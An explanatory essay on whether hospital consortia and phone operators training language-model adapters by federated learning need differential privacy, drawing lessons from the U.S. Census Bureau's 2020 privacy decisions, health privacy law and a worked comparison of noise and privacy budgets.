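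The opinion omits topics on which a hospital most needs guidance. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* points out that it does not cover special-category data, impact assessments or data protection by design. Health records are special-category data, which organisations may process only on a short list of grounds. Under the regulation, organisations must consider the state of the art when they choose safeguards, and assess high-risk processing before it begins. A regulator could reasonably ask a consortium why it did not use differential privacy, so the consortium needs a written answer. It also can't assume that updates are anonymous just because the notes stayed at the hospital. If the server could rebuild text from an update, the update is probably personal data too.

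In the United States, the Privacy Rule under HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law, treats data as de-identified if an expert determines that the risk of identification is very small, or if the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier and doesn't know that the remaining information could identify someone. The second method coarsens and suppresses data. It removes names and exact dates and groups everyone aged 90 or over. It also allows no location more precise than a state, except for the first three digits of a ZIP code where the area has more than 20,000 people, so tables for single census blocks would fail it.

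Neither route sets a numerical limit on risk or requires a formal guarantee, though an expert could cite a formal guarantee as evidence. Hospitals may also share identifiable records for some purposes under contract. Removing identifiers from free text is harder than removing columns from a table, since a note may describe the patient as the mayor of a small town. A consortium that relies on the checklist would be wise to also sign an agreement with whoever runs the server, in case an update reveals something the software missed.

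An operator can't argue, as the Bureau did, that an absolute legal duty leaves it little choice. It has to justify adding noise, or leaving it out, by weighing privacy risk against accuracy.

### Comparing alternatives at equal protection

The Bureau compared swapping, suppression and noise under the same attack, which was fairer than comparing the 2020 tables with the less protected 2010 ones, as many users did. *Issues Encountered Deploying Differential Privacy* (2018), a paper from the Bureau's early work on the system, describes the alternative to formal noise as publishing dramatically fewer tables and hoping that they don't reveal too much. The Data Foundation makes a similar point about the 2026 order. Coarsening still trades usefulness for confidentiality, because it publishes data for larger areas and leaves out some tables.

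An operator should compare its options in the same way. Suppose a consortium is choosing between an adapter trained with noise and one trained without noise on notes that software has stripped of names. Comparing only their test scores would favour the second. For a fair comparison, the consortium should run the same membership and extraction attacks on both, adjust the settings until the attacks do about equally well, and then compare the scores. Someone who knows about each defence should carry out the attacks, since simple defences have often stopped one attack and failed against the next.

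Before the 2026 ban, a working group at the U.S. Census Bureau compared ten methods for protecting block populations in 2030 against seven principles. A good method should:

- allow a meaningful assessment of disclosure risk
- allow a meaningful assessment of its effect on the statistics
- let the agency target protection where it matters most
- let the agency target accuracy in the same way
- track the cumulative risk over time
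- be transparent
- be feasible

The group chose formal noise. The list would also be useful to a consortium. Secure aggregation is feasible and reduces accuracy very little, but it doesn't provide a way to measure the remaining risk or add it up across rounds. Noise makes that risk measurable but hurts accuracy for small clients.

A consortium can also choose to release nothing, whereas the law requires the Bureau to give states redistricting data within a year of the census. Each hospital can fine-tune an adapter on its own notes and keep it from the other members, which requires no noise. If noise would make a joint adapter serve the members worse than the adapters they could train alone, the consortium has no reason to release it.

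### How the Bureau lost its users' trust

*Algorithmic Transparency and Participation through the Handoff Lens* (Abdu, Chambers and colleagues, 2024), a study of the Bureau's decision, notes that transparency and public participation are the usual proposals for keeping government algorithms accountable. The Bureau offered both, publishing its code, running webinars and asking for comments, but relations with its users got worse. boyd and Sarathy draw on four years of fieldwork and 47 interviews to explain why. Many users had not known that the Bureau had been altering its data since 1990, and some felt deceived when it defended the new noise by pointing out errors in data it had long asked them to trust.

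The Bureau was right to attack its own tables before it chose a new method. An operator can do the same with published attacks, using its own adapter rank, batch size and number of local steps. But the Bureau was slow to show its evidence. Hawes's slides of February 2020 gave the headline figure of 52 million confirmed reidentifications, but the National Academies panel still could not see the full study when it reported in 2023. The study was the public basis for the decision, yet its peer review had not finished either. Senior officials had also played down the danger to the public while citing the same results as a strong reason to abandon swapping. An operator should show clients the attack, including where it failed, before they have to accept a less accurate model.

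The Bureau also asked its users the wrong question. A 2018 notice invited them to say which tables they needed, but did not explain that the Bureau would use the answers to decide where to put the noise. Users replied that they needed all the data. The Bureau then published code, which few could use, when most wanted sample data to test. An operator that asks doctors how much privacy loss they would accept will probably learn as little. It would learn more by showing them drafts from two models trained on public notes, one with noise and one without, and asking which errors they could accept.

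Clients in a consortium have an advantage over census users, who treated the swapped 2010 tables as the truth because they had nothing else to compare them with. Each hospital has its own records and can measure exactly how much the noise worsens its results. Noise may also be easier to accept in a consortium's first joint adapter than in a model already in use. boyd and Sarathy recall, as an earlier case, OnTheMap, a 2008 Bureau tool that shows where workers live and work. Noise allowed the Bureau to publish data there that it had never released, whereas in 2020 noise made a familiar product worse.

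The Bureau was much better at stating its parameters, though it never set a total budget for all its 2020 products. The National Academies put the combined ε of the two main files at 53 and found that users had no understandable measure of how much the higher values raised the risk. Hawes had offered one, using an example in which Sara thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that Joe is 43. If Joe answers the census truthfully, the published data can raise her estimate to at most 13.1 per cent at an ε of 1 and 52.7 per cent at an ε of 2. These figures multiply Sara's odds by e^(2ε), presumably because replacing a record means removing one and adding another. The limit on Hawes's chart passes 99 per cent at an ε of about 4.3, and the Bureau later chose 17.14 for the redistricting file's tables about people. By the Bureau's own chart, that value gave essentially no protection, although tests showed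 that the noise still stopped the known attack. An operator can avoid this embarrassing mismatch by reporting ρ and detection rates from the start.

Accuracy measures need a share of the privacy budget too. The Bureau used an ε of 3 to publish figures on how households in each census tract had responded. Three percentages that should have added up to roughly 100 often didn't, so nobody could use them to judge the quality of the count. If a consortium plans to publish scores for each hospital, it should set aside enough of the budget to make them usable.

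### Who decides

John Abowd, the Bureau's chief scientist, said in Oliver Wyman Forum's *How the US Census Is Balancing Data Needs and Privacy* that the engineers were told not to choose the level of privacy. They were to show senior executives a curve of the best accuracy available at each level and let them pick a point. He also warned that a method can easily fall short of the curve and waste both privacy and accuracy. The same division of work seems right for a consortium of hospitals, with the boards choosing how much risk to accept and the engineers looking for waste, such as loose privacy accounting or an oversized adapter.

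An operator can change its settings before any release, so it will face the same pressure to raise the privacy budget that the Bureau's executives faced, with fewer people watching. It helps if the members' agreement states the maximum ρ and names the body that may raise it.

The 2026 order shows that others can overrule an expert decision. The working group's choice for 2030 lasted only until the Commerce Department banned the whole class of methods, and an operator's owners or regulators could do something similar. The National Academies criticise the Bureau for having no backup plan if its new method failed. A consortium can keep a backup with few extra resources by having each hospital maintain its own local adapter.

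### Ten hospitals

Suppose the ten hospitals train for 100 rounds with a noise multiplier of 10. A second operator trains the same adapter with 10,000 phones per round, each taking part once. The table shows the hospitals under two units of privacy. In the middle column, each hospital takes one step per round on all 5,000 of its patients, and each patient's notes form one record.

| | Hospitals, protecting a whole hospital | Hospitals, protecting one patient | Phones, protecting a whole phone |
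|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors to each average | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Noise in the average, in clipping lengths | 2,900 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| Accumulated noise after 100 rounds | 29,000 | 5.8 | 29 |
| Largest possible accumulated signal | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total ρ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Highest detection rate at 1% false alarms | 9% | 9% | 1.3% |

Protecting a whole hospital is not feasible. Even if all the updates pointed in the same direction throughout training, the noise would be almost 300 times as long as the signal. Some of that noise would do no harm, but a consortium of ten would be unlikely to rely on that. With a noise multiplier of 1, the noise would still be 29 times as long as the largest signal, and the hospital would have almost no protection.

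Protecting one patient rather than a whole hospital divides the noise by 5,000, the number of patients at each hospital, without changing ρ. The real signal will be well below 100, because the clipping length now applies to one patient's gradient instead of a hospital's whole update, and patients' gradients are less aligned than the table's best case assumes. Still, the noise is low enough that training could work. This is also the unit that health privacy law protects. Facts about a hospital itself, such as its infection rate, would have to be protected by contract or carefully removed from the notes.

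This option requires the hospitals to exchange updates after every step, so they get 100 large steps instead of 100 rounds of longer local training. They also have to share the noise. If each adds a tenth of the variance under secure aggregation, one curious hospital can subtract its own noise, but this raises ρ only from 0.5 to 0.56. Nine colluding hospitals would raise ρ to 5 for the tenth hospital's patients, enough to detect one of them 80 per cent of the time. If the members are worried about collusion, each can add the full variance, which raises the noise in the average to 1.8 clipping lengths. When the noise is shared, a patient treated at two of the hospitals has a ρ of up to 2, so the hospitals should match their patient lists securely or report the higher ρ.

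The patient-level guarantee seems the right starting point for these hospitals, but they should not adopt it automatically. They could practice on public medical text, then compare the noisy joint adapter with each hospital's local one on notes that neither was trained on. Published accuracy losses vary so widely that either adapter could do better. With 500 patients at each hospital instead of 5,000, the noise would be ten times as large, and having each hospital train its own adapter would look much better.

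### Ten thousand phones a round

The phone operator has an easier decision because its noise is a thousandth as long as the hospitals' noise when they protect whole institutions, and its guarantee still covers everything a phone contributes. The operator doesn't need a noise multiplier as high as 10. With a multiplier of 3, the noise in each average falls to 0.87 clipping lengths, ρ rises to 0.056 and an attacker can detect a phone's participation at most 2.3 per cent of the time. Even a multiplier of 1 would give a ρ of 0.5, the same as the hospitals'.

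These figures require at least a million phones that actually take part, since 100 rounds use a million places. A language with fewer speakers would need phones to take part repeatedly, which would weaken the guarantee. The example also goes beyond current practice. The adapter alone has nearly as many parameters as the largest models on Google's newest keyboard system, and each phone would also have to run the 7-billion-parameter base model.

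Phone users can't inspect the server, negotiate a contract or check what other participants do. They type passwords, diagnoses and messages to their families, and a company that trains on this text usually ships the model to all its users. With so many contributors, differential privacy also reduces the model's accuracy only slightly. An operator in this position would need a very good reason to leave it out.

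### When to do without a formal guarantee

Some consortia can reasonably train without differential privacy. Hospitals under a single owner may already let the same staff read all the records, so a joint adapter reveals little that its users couldn't look up. A group that trains on equipment manuals or published guidelines has few people to protect.

The decision is harder for a consortium that needs the joint model but finds that noise destroys its value. It could still go ahead without noise if only members receive the adapter, customers see only filtered answers, and strong attacks find little. Members should then treat the adapter as personal data and apply the access limits and deletion rules this requires. They can also forbid one another to attempt extraction. The National Academies recommend penalties for people who deliberately disclose confidential statistics, and point to a British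 law that makes it an offence to reidentify people in de-identified data without permission. Such a ban helps more against careless colleagues than determined ones, because the other hospitals would have no record of an attack on a downloaded adapter.

Official statisticians elsewhere have made similar choices. For the 2021 censuses, the European Statistical System recommended methods that keep the noise within fixed limits, which rules out the strictest form of differential privacy but keeps figures for small areas usable. Britain combined such noise with swapping and suppression. A consortium could likewise add a little noise to obstruct known attacks, provided it doesn't advertise an ε. Members could learn almost nothing about their protection from a stated ε of 100, but might still be reassured by it.

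Public release is different because the operator can't withdraw an adapter that anyone can download when a better attack appears, and attacks on model updates have improved noticeably within two years. The Bureau faced the same problem with its 2010 tables. Several executives told boyd and Sarathy that the Bureau's leaders had worried that the tables might be vulnerable, but the leaders kept the protections used in 2000 and relied, in boyd and Sarathy's words, on "swapping and public ignorance". When the Bureau itself began to reconstruct individual records from the tables six years later, it could no longer withdraw them. An operator that wants to publish its weights should add noise with a privacy guarantee it can state, or train only on text it would be willing to publish.
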